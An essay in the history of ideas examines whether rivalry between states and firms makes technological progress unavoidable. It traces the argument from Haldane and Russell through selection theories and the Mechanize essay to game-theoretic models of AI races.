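# Whether competition between states and firms makes technological progress unavoidable

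## Haldane's argument and what "unavoidable" can mean

The competition thesis is the claim that rivalry between states and between firms makes technological progress unavoidable for as long as the rivalry lasts. If it is true, a society that comes to fear a technology still cannot give it up, because some rival would take the profit or the military advantage. People have applied the thesis to weapons, biology and, recently, artificial intelligence, and theorists have since recast it as a process of selection among societies. An early, compact version comes from "Daedalus, or Science and the Future", a paper that the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane read to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion club, on 4 February 1923. Haldane was thirty and taught biochemistry at the university. He had fought in the First World War and would later write a defence of chemical weapons. The paper came out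 as a short book that November, and the American edition of April 1924 was in its ninth printing by June 1925.

### The argument of *Daedalus*

*Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924) opens with two memories. One is of a 1915 battle in which the shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the men like their servants. The other is of a new star over India, which he suggests might have been an inhabited world whose people had carried out "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity". Both make him wonder whether science will eventually destroy people or reduce them to attendants on machines. Before surveying the sciences for an answer, he spends a few pages on whether there is any hope of stopping research.

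He begins with a concession. Research is a very recent human activity, and "a sufficiently universal protest of mankind" could still arrest it. In his view this had happened before: public opinion in the Middle Ages made research so dangerous as to be practically impossible. So nothing in the nature of science makes it unstoppable. What Haldane doubts is that such a protest will succeed "so long as our present economic and national systems continue". Set out in steps, his reasoning is roughly this:

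1. Only a protest by very nearly everyone could stop research.
2. Under capitalism, owners profit from research. They will therefore protect the scientist, as one of the geese that lay their golden eggs, even if they do not always pay a living wage.
3. Competing nations draw advantages from research and will hardly give them up, even if they manage to prevent war.
4. So while capitalism and competitive nationalism last, too many powerful people have a reason to keep research going for the protest to become universal enough.

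Haldane leaves the last step to the reader and concludes only that research "has little to fear". He words this as a hedged forecast.

The reasons in steps 2 and 3 differ more than they seem to. Haldane's capitalist supports research because it is profitable, and a monopolist would have the same motive. Only the argument about nations depends on rivalry. The usual form of the competition thesis goes beyond Haldane's text by putting firms under the same pressure as states. This addition may well be sound, since a firm that stops research can lose ground to firms that continue, but it needs its own evidence. As his remark about war indicates, Haldane does not rest his case on arms races. On his account, a treaty that abolished war but left separate, competing nations would not put research at risk.

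Owners and governments will protect the research that serves them, but Haldane gives no reason to think that all research does. A page later he complains that "sentimentalism" hampers medical research in Britain through legislation, presumably the laws on animal experiments. Britain in 1923 was therefore restricting a branch of research even though it was capitalist and nationalist.

Haldane then considers whether a change of political system might stop research. The most likely change in Britain was a Labour government, which he thought "little more hopeful" for anyone who wanted research to stop. Labour was the only British party with the fostering of research in its official programme. Haldane thought it might treat biologists better than capitalism did, and that it would be just as friendly to physics and chemistry if their results led at once to shorter hours and not to unemployment.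 That condition is the only thing he names that might turn a government against research. The rest of the passage fits poorly with the competition thesis. If research would be as safe under Labour, then it is protected because whoever governs finds it useful, and rivalry is only one source of that usefulness. A defender of the thesis could answer that a Labour Britain would still have faced rival nations, but Haldane appeals only to what the party and its voters want.

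Haldane also considers whether civilisation might collapse and take science with it, as he thought had happened in parts of Russia. He gives this little weight, because a collapse would most likely only postpone the problem for a few thousand years, and first-rate research was still going on even in Russia.

Science might also run out of problems. In G. K. Chesterton's novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill*, London still has hansom cabs a century on because invention has ceased. Haldane treats the novel as a failed prophecy because, he says, there was a hansom cab in a museum within six years. The political scientist Charles Rubin (2005) points out in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, a study of the debate Haldane set off, that Chesterton was making fun of people who, like Haldane, predict the future. In his serious reply, which takes up most of the lecture, Haldane surveys unfinished sciences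 and makes forecasts that range from wind power stored as liquid hydrogen to birth outside the womb.

Late in the lecture, Haldane adds a motive that has nothing to do with profit or nations. Something urges the biologist on "apart from all utilitarian considerations", and for a few people reason itself has become a passion. He sees science as the free play of reason and imagination, and also as a service that a few people perform for a public that wants "wealth, comfort and victory". Together with the early pages, this explains more fully why research continues. Curious people do it, and owners, voters and governments pay for it and protect it. Of the three things the public wants, only victory requires an opponent, so curiosity and the wish for wealth and comfort would remain if rivalry ended.

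### Science against war

In the closing pages, Haldane takes up the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He replies that the power science gives has already done some good. For thousands of years, he says, idealists urged that wars should cease and the world unite under one rule, but nobody listened while any alternative remained. The First World War changed that by reducing war to absurdity. Haldane credits men like the chemists Joseph Black and August Kekulé and the flight pioneer Samuel Langley, whose work increased human power until states had to form the League of Nations, the nucleus of an international government.

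Haldane does not claim that the League will grow into a world state. He thinks it may take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority, and he sees a fair chance that such a war will make world organisation impossible, leaving mankind to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity. But he thinks applied science has a general tendency to magnify injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and end them at the source. Earlier in the lecture he predicts that science will make industrial injustice as self-destructive as it is now making international injustice.

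Haldane thus argues that capitalism and nationalism keep research going, and that research eventually brings both to an end, at least in their present form. These claims are consistent, because the first is only that research continues while the two systems last. The first also supports the second, because nations that could stop research at will would never be forced to unite. Haldane does not say what a world state would do about research. On his premises, it would have no rival to fear and so could stop research if its citizens and owners agreed. He leaves the use of the new powers to "religion and aesthetic".

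Haldane assumes in the early pages that nations will hardly forgo the advantages of research, but in the closing pages he has the same nations, once frightened enough, give up their sovereignty, which is a far larger sacrifice. If fear can lead them to merge, it is hard to see why it could never lead them to a smaller step, such as agreeing to forgo one weapon. Haldane could reply that a nation that gives up research still faces its rivals, whereas a world state removes them. That difference is real once the world state exists, but creating one still requires several nations to act together against their separate interests, and an agreement on a single technology would require no more than that.

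Rubin raises a different objection, based on Haldane's claim that biological inventions tend to begin as perversions and end as rituals, as people go from being disgusted by them to getting used to them to defending them. If morals adapt to inventions in this way, Rubin argues, new norms may blind people to a self-destructive course, and they may never find it intolerable. The objection is especially strong against Haldane, who says elsewhere in the lecture that when he and his fellow soldiers met death at close quarters, most of them "failed completely to take it seriously". It is weaker against the general idea, because bombs hurt people whatever their norms are, and Haldane expected that in the next war nobody would be behind the front line.

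### Russell's reply

The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered Haldane in *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924), a lecture in the series "Is Civilization Decaying?" run by the Fabian Society, a British socialist group. The title refers to Daedalus's son in Greek myth, who flew rashly on the wings his father made and died. Russell wrote that long experience of statesmen and governments made him fear that science would promote "the power of dominant groups" and do little for happiness. Like Haldane, he limited his claims to a world in which existing political and economic institutions remained. He did not discuss whether anyone could stop research. He expected it to serve the passions its owners already had, because science gives people more power to satisfy their desires without changing those desires. He compared people, who fight too much, to dogs, which overeat because they descend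 from wolves, for whom food was scarce.

Russell's account of how rivalry comes to control science is more detailed than Haldane's. Machinery lets each worker produce more, so fewer are needed to provide necessities. In Britain the gain went first into a larger population, then into comfort, and finally into war and the preparation for it: armed forces, munitions works, diplomats, teachers of patriotism, the press, and a considerable proportion of scientists. Meanwhile railways and the telegraph let a single centre control very large organisations, nearly all of which stopped at the national border. Competition, once between firms, was now mainly between nations. Russell therefore treats capital and nation as a single support for research, whereas Haldane treats them as separate.

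Russell also thinks that most rich and energetic people care more about winning than about money. He says that two oil groups that cover the world between them would grow richer by combining, but hold off because it would take the zest out of life. Similarly, two football teams could score many more goals by taking turns, but nobody proposes it. This matters for whether rivals can agree to hold back, because firms that want profit have a reason to sign any agreement that makes them all richer, while firms that mainly want to beat each other do not. But Russell's evidence is only an analogy and an assertion about character, and the oil industry soon contradicted his example. In 1928 the heads of Standard Oil of New Jersey, Royal Dutch Shell and Anglo-Persian met at Achnacarry in Scotland and agreed to keep their market shares as they were.

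A passage in *Icarus* counts against the idea that nations always get what they need to compete. Russell says that the French collectively want a populous France that can defeat its enemies, but individually want small families so that they can leave more to each child and spend less on schooling. Most governments opposed birth control, partly because they wanted large armies, but it spread anyway. This technology advanced because individuals wanted it, even though it weakened the nation against its rivals, so pressure on a state does not automatically become pressure on its people.

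Russell considers whether kindliness, agreement among industries or world government could restrain the misuse of science. For kindliness, he imagines a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers on a given day and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would have to be benevolent already, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into recruits. He thinks national industries are unlikely to agree to divide the world's markets and raw materials while men too rich to care about losses run big business. That leaves world government, which he expects to come only by force, through the victory of one group, "say the United States". It would be cruel at first, but after half a dozen failed revolts its rulers would feel secure. Without rivalry to motivate them, they would become less tyrannical and less energetic, and would stop working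 everyone so hard.

On that last point, Russell is closer to the competition thesis than Haldane is, because he expects effort to slacken once rivalry ends. Rubin asks why rivalry would not return as soon as the central control loosens, and Russell has no answer. Russell ends by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

### Four questions in one word

Haldane and Russell argue about science in general over very long periods. People who invoke competition today are usually concerned with the narrower question of whether a government or company could decline to build a particular technology. "Unavoidable" is used for both claims, and evidence that settles one may not bear on the other. Four questions help distinguish them.

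The claim that progress is unavoidable can be about progress in general or about one technology. Haldane's is about research as a whole. What is true of the whole need not be true of each part, as his own complaint about medical research shows. Even if science never stops, people could still leave many particular things unbuilt.

A claim that a technology is unavoidable may concern research, development or deployment. Research finds something out, development turns the finding into a working device, and deployment puts the device to use. Haldane writes mainly about research and Russell mainly about deployment. A state may study and manufacture a poison but never release it, so someone who says that it "could not be stopped" has to say which step they mean.

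Whether a technology will arrive is a separate question from when. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy imagines rerunning human history from shortly after the species evolved and asks how much of today's technology would reappear. He concludes that early accidents matter a great deal, because there are very many possible technologies, inventors explore them haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. Policy can therefore probably change much about the timing, order and details of what people invent. But he suspects that the major technological paradigms would eventually appear, because inventors can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes. None of these reasons involves rivalry, so even if Clancy is right about the long run, competition need not be the cause.

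The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a stronger conjecture about the long run. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological efforts do not cease. Haldane was arguing about whether that condition holds. Delaying a technology can also be worthwhile even if it does eventually come, because the order of events can matter. Haldane hopes that a world state will arrive before a war makes one impossible.

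To ask whether one actor could stop technological progress, or only all of them together, we need to define restraint. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or gave up, describes restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and treats delay separately. Maas also warns that it is hard to establish why people gave a technology up, since some thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Such cases do not test the competition thesis, which predicts only that nobody will pass up an advantage. For this thesis, restraint is therefore a decision not to develop, or not to deploy, a technology that an actor could pursue and expects to gain from. It is unilateral if one actor holds back whatever its rivals do, and coordinated if several rivals each hold back on condition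 that the others do too.

According to Verfassungsblog, sceptics about restraint in AI think that a single actor will not hold back because the technology offers such strong advantages, and that a group will not because a worldwide ban would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. Haldane's "sufficiently universal protest" is close to coordinated restraint on the largest possible scale, and he grants that it would work.

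A proposal from 1927 shows how far the answers can differ. That September, the Bishop of Ripon preached in Leeds, where the British Association for the Advancement of Science had been meeting. He suggested that people outside scientific circles might be no less happy if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for about ten years and the energy went into learning how to live together. According to Time's *At Leeds*, the New York Times thought he could hardly be serious. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who was alarmed by trains going forty miles an hour. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) was more sympathetic but also found the idea impractical, and noted that the bishop had exempted all physiological research.

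The bishop asked only for a ten-year pause in research in two fields. Its effect would have depended on which countries took part. If Britain alone had closed its laboratories, James Chadwick would not have found the neutron at Cambridge in 1932, but physicists in Paris were already working with the same radiation and would probably have found it soon afterwards. A pause in every country until 1937 would have delayed the discovery of the neutron and, very likely, of nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938, less than a year before the Second World War. The atomic bomb might well have been built eventually, after research resumed, but probably not during that war.

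People were still discussing a holiday for science nine years later, when Sir William Bragg rejected the idea as president of the Royal Society. According to the New Zealand Herald's *No Holiday for Science* (1936), he said that no nation could safely accept "such an intellectual disarmament" in the face of the world. This is Haldane's argument from nationalism. It is a good argument against closing the laboratories of one country, but it has no force against closing them everywhere, since no nation would then fall behind another. Bragg added that the world could not do without research either, because science still had evils to overcome. That may be a reason not to stop research, but it does not settle whether people could stop it.

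## Theory: competition as a process of selection

Haldane's argument depends on what owners and governments want. Later theorists built a version that relies much less on motives. If the states and firms that use a powerful technology tend to outlast those that do not, the technology will spread even if hardly anyone likes it, much as a trait spreads through a species without any animal choosing it. In general form, the argument runs:

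1. Some technologies make the states or firms that use them considerably richer or more powerful than those that do not.
2. States and firms compete, and nobody reliably protects the ones that fall behind.
3. For each such technology, at least one competitor will adopt it.
4. The adopters then conquer the competitors that go without it, take their markets, or frighten them into copying.
5. So, given time, only adopters remain.

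The argument is powerful because a single adopter is enough to start the process, but most versions assume that there will be one. If every competitor holds back, no adopter exists to conquer or outsell the others, so selection cannot favor the technology. The argument therefore counts directly against unilateral restraint. It counts against coordinated restraint only if some competitor is bound to abandon it, which depends on how rivals reason about each other. The argument also includes the qualification "given time", but no premise establishes how much time is needed.

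### From factories to armies

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels applied this reasoning to firms. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) they wrote that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without "constantly revolutionising the instruments of production", and Marx explained why in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A manufacturer who installs a better machine can make goods more cheaply than rivals, sell them slightly below the going price and still earn extra profit. Rivals must then install the machine too or lose their customers. Once they all have it, the price falls and the extra profit disappears, so manufacturers need another improvement to regain it.

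Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate about technological determinism to a different remark by Marx, that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill produces one with industrial capitalists. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The competition thesis depends only on the account of why manufacturers keep buying machines, not on the remark about how machines affect society.

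The economist William Baumol updated that account in *The Free-Market Innovation Machine* (2002). In high-technology industries, he argued, large firms compete less through price than through new products. Each sets its research budget by watching its rivals. None dares to spend less than the others, and when one sees a promising opening and spends more, the rest follow, so budgets rise and don't fall back. Baumol's account therefore includes the pressure on firms that Haldane's argument lacks. It does little to show that any single technology is unavoidable, though, because a firm can keep its research budget and drop one line of work. Firms also compete under laws. If a government bans a product and enforces the ban, a firm that obeys loses no customers to its domestic rivals, who have to obey as well. It can still lose customers to firms abroad, so the argument about firms also depends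 on what states do, and states have no government above them to enforce a common ban.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have nobody to call on for help, so they have to look after themselves, and those that do it badly suffer. States therefore copy whatever seems to have worked for the most successful ones. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental powers and Japan quickly imitated its military staff system. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad extend the idea from armies to technology in general. They argue that countries adopt technology so that others cannot attack or coerce them.

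The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), described how much a state must copy to get modern weapons. It needs factories and engineers, and for those it needs schools, taxes and an administration that can override local lords. This is often called defensive modernisation, and Japan after the arrival of American warships in 1853 is a standard example. Japan had not been conquered, but its leaders had seen what Western powers were doing to China and acted before the same could happen to them.

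In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for *Fortune* magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), a founder of game theory and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether technological progress could be controlled. He thought that industry had absorbed its upheavals as long as it had new territory to spread into, and that the earth was now running out of room. He called banning the most dangerous technologies one by one a "pseudosolution". He argued that fields of technology depend on one another so closely that in the long run only an end to all progress would stop any of them. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together to separate for long. Military secrecy lasts perhaps five years, which may be long enough for an army but not for a permanent ban. Because a violator could put the harmful technique to military use, there is also "a competitive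 premium on infringement". A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement by an authority so strong that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems.

Von Neumann thought the most important obstacle to prohibiting invention was that doing so goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age, a reason unrelated to rivalry. He wrote that people would accept a prohibition only after the disasters they feared had already happened.

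He expected any separation of useful from harmful subjects to break down within about ten years. Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs share their physics and some of their industrial facilities, yet seventy years later about thirty countries run power reactors and only nine have nuclear weapons. International inspectors have helped keep the two apart, with far less authority than he thought necessary.

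In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined these strands into a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies can try many combinations of machines and institutions, but military and economic competition weeds out those that leave advantageous technologies unused, and so pushes the survivors along similar paths. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a wider theory of selection, which allows for other pressures on what people build. He argues that it holds best for many societies over long periods, and that it requires competition severe enough that falling behind harms a society, since under weak competition a society can follow a different path for a long time.

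Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the long run in his technological completion conjecture, but without relying on competitive selection. He doesn't say when or in what order technologies will arrive, and he writes about capabilities, which people can often achieve with more than one device. The conjecture could therefore be true even if nobody built a particular dangerous machine for several centuries. Bostrom has also long recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

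### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses, and that bans can only delay them. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

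Much of the evidence Barnett and colleagues present concerns discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran their first jet engines within a month or so of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. As a recent example, they estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and GPT-4 followed in 2022.

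This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely matters. If Hall had taken up another subject, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But all these inventors were trying to succeed and nobody was trying to stop them, so their simultaneous inventions are weak evidence of what would happen if governments in different countries agreed not to develop a technology.

The essay also compares the Spanish with the Aztecs. The two peoples had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs also had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. Among other things, the comparison leaves out that the Aztecs had built one of the largest cities in the world without iron tools or carts, although people in the region had put wheels on small clay figures. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising differences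 between premodern technologies, concludes instead that the "tech tree" has more workable branches than people assume. The Spanish conquest is better evidence for selection than these similarities are for convergence. Within about two years of Cortés's arrival, the Spanish had taken the Aztec capital with steel, horses and guns, helped by many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can easily restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, which coal or gas can replace. They think the proper test is a technology that nothing else can replace, like nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them. But nuclear weapons fit that description less well than they suppose, because an ally's protection can evidently serve as a substitute. Most of the industrial countries that could have built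 nuclear weapons have not, and several of those, including Germany and Japan, rely on American ones. Where an ally provides such protection, the premise that nobody protects those who fall behind is false.

Their other examples are of failed controls. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition but could not keep it from spreading. These cases show how hard it is to confine a technology once somebody has it, which supports the claim that rivals copy. They do not test restraint, because each government went on using the technology it tried to deny to others.

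Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, so one generation without it proves little. That is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to saying that prevention fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This claim is useful only if we can tell beforehand which technologies those are. Otherwise, a defender can explain away any technology that people gave up by saying that its advantage must have been too small or too slow.

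*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, in which case it could choose its route through the tech tree. This is only a possibility, but it challenges the right premise, that somebody will always adopt a new technology. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects total determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. Determinists need not welcome the result. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of determinism and treats it as a reason to worry about AI, since rulers who no longer need their citizens' work may not treat them well.

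### Whether those that fall behind disappear

Waltz himself pointed out that few states die, while many firms do. He asked which were more likely to be around in a hundred years, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson, and he bet on the states. The Soviet Union lasted only another twelve years, but the other five still exist. The low death rate of states is a problem for a theory of selection, which requires the unfit to disappear fairly often.

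States disappeared more often before 1945. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal reports in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Conquest has destroyed almost no states since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. On her account, the danger of falling behind depends on political arrangements, which have already changed once.

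Even in the earlier period, the states that were conquered were not consistently the weak ones. Buffer states such as Poland, which lie between rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, while the relationship between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. This does not rule out some selection for better weapons, because power is not the same as technology.

Counts of recognised states may also miss many of the losers. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes a book in which the political scientist Douglas Lemke uses data since 1810 on "territorial contenders", a wider group that includes actors without international recognition. Defeat makes these contenders more likely to die, as the selection argument predicts. But the norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered their death rate even more than it lowered that of recognised states, and the findings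 fit the idea of a rule-based international society better than they fit realism, Waltz's school.

If rivals seldom destroy the states that fall behind, the selection argument has to rely mainly on states copying their rivals. Leaders choose whether to copy, and their choice depends on what they expect to happen if they do nothing. They may overestimate the danger, and an ally or a credible inspection may reassure them. So for states today, the argument loses much of its advantage over Haldane's, because it again depends on people's motives and beliefs.

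### Choices within a technology's path

Social constructivists, who study how social groups shape technologies, doubt that there is a single path along which competition could push firms or states. They often cite a case from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who later criticised the school. Winner described how the McCormick reaper works in Chicago installed pneumatic moulding machines in the mid-1880s, at an estimated cost of half a million dollars. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled men could run them, and Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the union of skilled moulders. He stopped using the machines after three years, and by then the union was gone. A large firm in a competitive industry had thus bought an inferior technology to gain power over its workers, and it survived.

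The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found room for choice even in the nuclear arms race. His history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), shows that the steady improvement in ballistic missile accuracy during the Cold War owed much to laboratories that promoted accuracy and military services that wanted to hit small, hardened targets, although it could easily look like the natural course of the technology. Airlines used closely related instruments, but their accuracy levelled off at an error of roughly one nautical mile per hour of flight, because airlines had little use for anything better and cared more about reliability and cost.

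Dafoe replies that both sides can be right at different scales. People inside a laboratory see many choices that could have gone another way. Across many societies and a century or two, most of those choices cancel out and the effect of competition becomes visible. The laboratories and armed services helped decide how accurate missiles would be, but it is much harder to believe that they decided whether the superpowers would have long-range missiles at all.

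This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case that matters most for restraint, a decision to leave one technology alone for fifty years. Such a decision is far bigger than the choice of a gyroscope but far smaller than the course of industrial civilisation. Whether a society could keep to it depends on how large an advantage the technology gives and how soon.

### How large an advantage, and how soon

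People often overestimate what a new weapon will do by itself. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, the American military historian Trevor Dupuy thought innovation was crucial but did not think technology itself had decided success or failure on the battlefield. He may have made an exception for the hydrogen bomb.

The timing varies just as much. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and need advances in other technologies before they reach their full effect. It argues that these technologies strengthen armies through many small applications and through more productive industry, and that both take a long time. The dynamo dates from 1866, but electrification in American industry did not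 take off until the 1920s. The US Navy could have begun to adopt radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would use invisible electric currents to blow up ammunition stores. In practice, electricity mostly gave them searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns.

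Submarines spread much faster. The US Navy introduced what historians generally count as the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Ding and Dafoe use the contrast to explain Russia's uneven performance. Russia nearly kept pace with Britain in submarines, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine minelayer. But it had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for critical parts. When Russia fought the Germans at Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men.

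These findings suggest that a state that declined a general-purpose technology would lose little for the first decade or two, and would have time to negotiate or reconsider. After that, adopting the technology might be very hard. Russia's army sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised industry, but could not make up for the country's lack of an electrical industry. A technology with many civil uses is also hard to decline in the first place, because no single decision introduces it.

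Ding and Dafoe apply the pattern to AI, whose full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear if it followed electricity's timetable. That date rests only on an analogy and is probably too late, because electrification needed new power stations and rebuilt factories, whereas much AI software can run on computers and networks that armies already have.

The more a technology raises growth, the sooner its adopter gains a large lead. Suppose that two blocs have economies of equal size, and only one adopts a technology, which makes its annual growth rate higher than the other's by *d* from then on. After *t* years the adopter's economy is e^(*dt*) times as large as its rival's, so it is *R* times as large after ln(*R*)/*d* years. It becomes twice as large in about 70 years (0.693/0.01) if the growth gap is 1 percentage point, and in about 14 years if the gap is 5 points.

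| Growth gap, in percentage points a year | Years to 1.2 to 1 | Years to 2 to 1 | Years to 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 69 | 139 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 |

A state can survive even when its rival's economy is twice as large. By most estimates the Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, but the Soviet Union kept up in nuclear weapons from about 1970 until it broke up in 1991 by spending a much larger share of its output on arms. The strain may have helped to bring it down, but only after two decades. A technology that adds 1 percentage point to growth, an extraordinary gain by historical standards, could therefore leave a bloc that abstained secure for a lifetime. The abstainers might still lose in the end, but selection would be too slow to rule out restraint over the period most people plan for.

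The calculation assumes a steady gap in growth rates, and its result depends heavily on the size of that gap. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to raise growth so much that any nation without it will quickly fall far behind. If they are right and the gap is 20 percentage points, a bloc that abstains has about a year before its rival's economy is a fifth larger, which is hardly long enough to negotiate a treaty.

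A new weapon can also give a state an advantage without economic growth. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. A large economy would be little help against a rival with such an invention. But the state with the weapon must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, which spent those four years building its own.

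## Game models of technology races

In the selection argument, competitors come under pressure to adopt a technology only after at least one of them has adopted it. Whether any of them does can depend on what each expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game model sets out the players, their options, and each player's payoff from every combination of options. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

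### Two rivals and a risky technology

Suppose A and B each choose whether to race for a new technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so gets 50 on average. Racing can also cause a disaster, in which case each side gets −100 instead. The probability of disaster is *p* if one side races and *q* if both do.

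If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back too. By racing, A gets 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. That is more than 50 only if *p* is below 0.25.

If B races, A gets −100*p* by holding back, because it wins nothing and still suffers any disaster. By racing, A gets 50(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 50 − 150*q*. So A does better by racing if *q* is below (1 + 2*p*)/3. The table gives A's payoffs for four pairs of risks.

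| *p*, *q* | Both hold back | A races alone | A holds back, B races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.15 | 50 | 80 | −10 | 27.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 50 | 40 | −30 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 0.3, 0.6 | 50 | 40 | −30 | −40 | Holding back is always better |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 50 | 60 | −20 | −40 | Chicken |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. With risks of 0.1 and 0.15, both sides race and each gets 27.5, whereas each would get 50 if neither raced. The competition thesis is right about unilateral restraint here, since a side that holds back alone gets −10. Exchanging promises does not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

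Once *p* passes 0.25, holding back is the better response to a rival who holds back. Risks of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore produce an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, and to race otherwise. Both holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *c*, holding back is worth 50*c* − 30(1 − *c*) to A and racing is worth 40*c* − 10(1 − *c*). Holding back is better if *c* is above two-thirds. Two rivals who would both rather stop can still race because they mistrust each other.

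If *p* stays at 0.3 but *q* rises above about 0.53, each side does better by not racing, even if the other races. Neither then needs a treaty or trust in the other to hold back. In a game of chicken, by contrast, each side wants to race only if the other does not, so one of them probably builds the technology while the other stays out.

The four games differ only in risk. The prize is the same in each, and the rivals want it equally. Rivalry alone therefore does not determine whether they race, and anyone who claims it does is assuming particular payoffs.

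### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument about AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace begins with a conventional arms race in which weapons cost one unit and the better-armed side takes ten units from the other. Building alone yields 9 and building together yields −1 each, and each side is always better off building. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. In this "suicide race", nobody has a reason to build, even if a rival is building. An intermediate case, in which building brings a 50% chance of ruin, is an assurance game. Building alone yields −1, building together yields −6 each, and holding back while the other side builds yields −10.

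Friends often tell Grace that if there is even a small chance of survival, and the other side will build AI anyway and has worse values, it is worth racing to build it first. Grace tested this argument with a model in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one version, AI that its makers have failed to align with human goals has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival puts all its effort into capability and would make somewhat worse use of winning. Grace finds that the other side should still put all its effort into safety, even though it would then have no chance of winning, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than winning with unsafe AI. Grace recognises that this result depends on how much of the safety work carries over to the rival. If the rival ignored the work, the benefit would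 disappear.

In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and so decides to sprint more carefully than Bob would. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that when companies and governments call AI a race and behave as if it were one, this does not show that their incentives make it one. The leaders of several cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A race that people enter by mistake still produces the technology, but better information could end it without changing anyone's interests.

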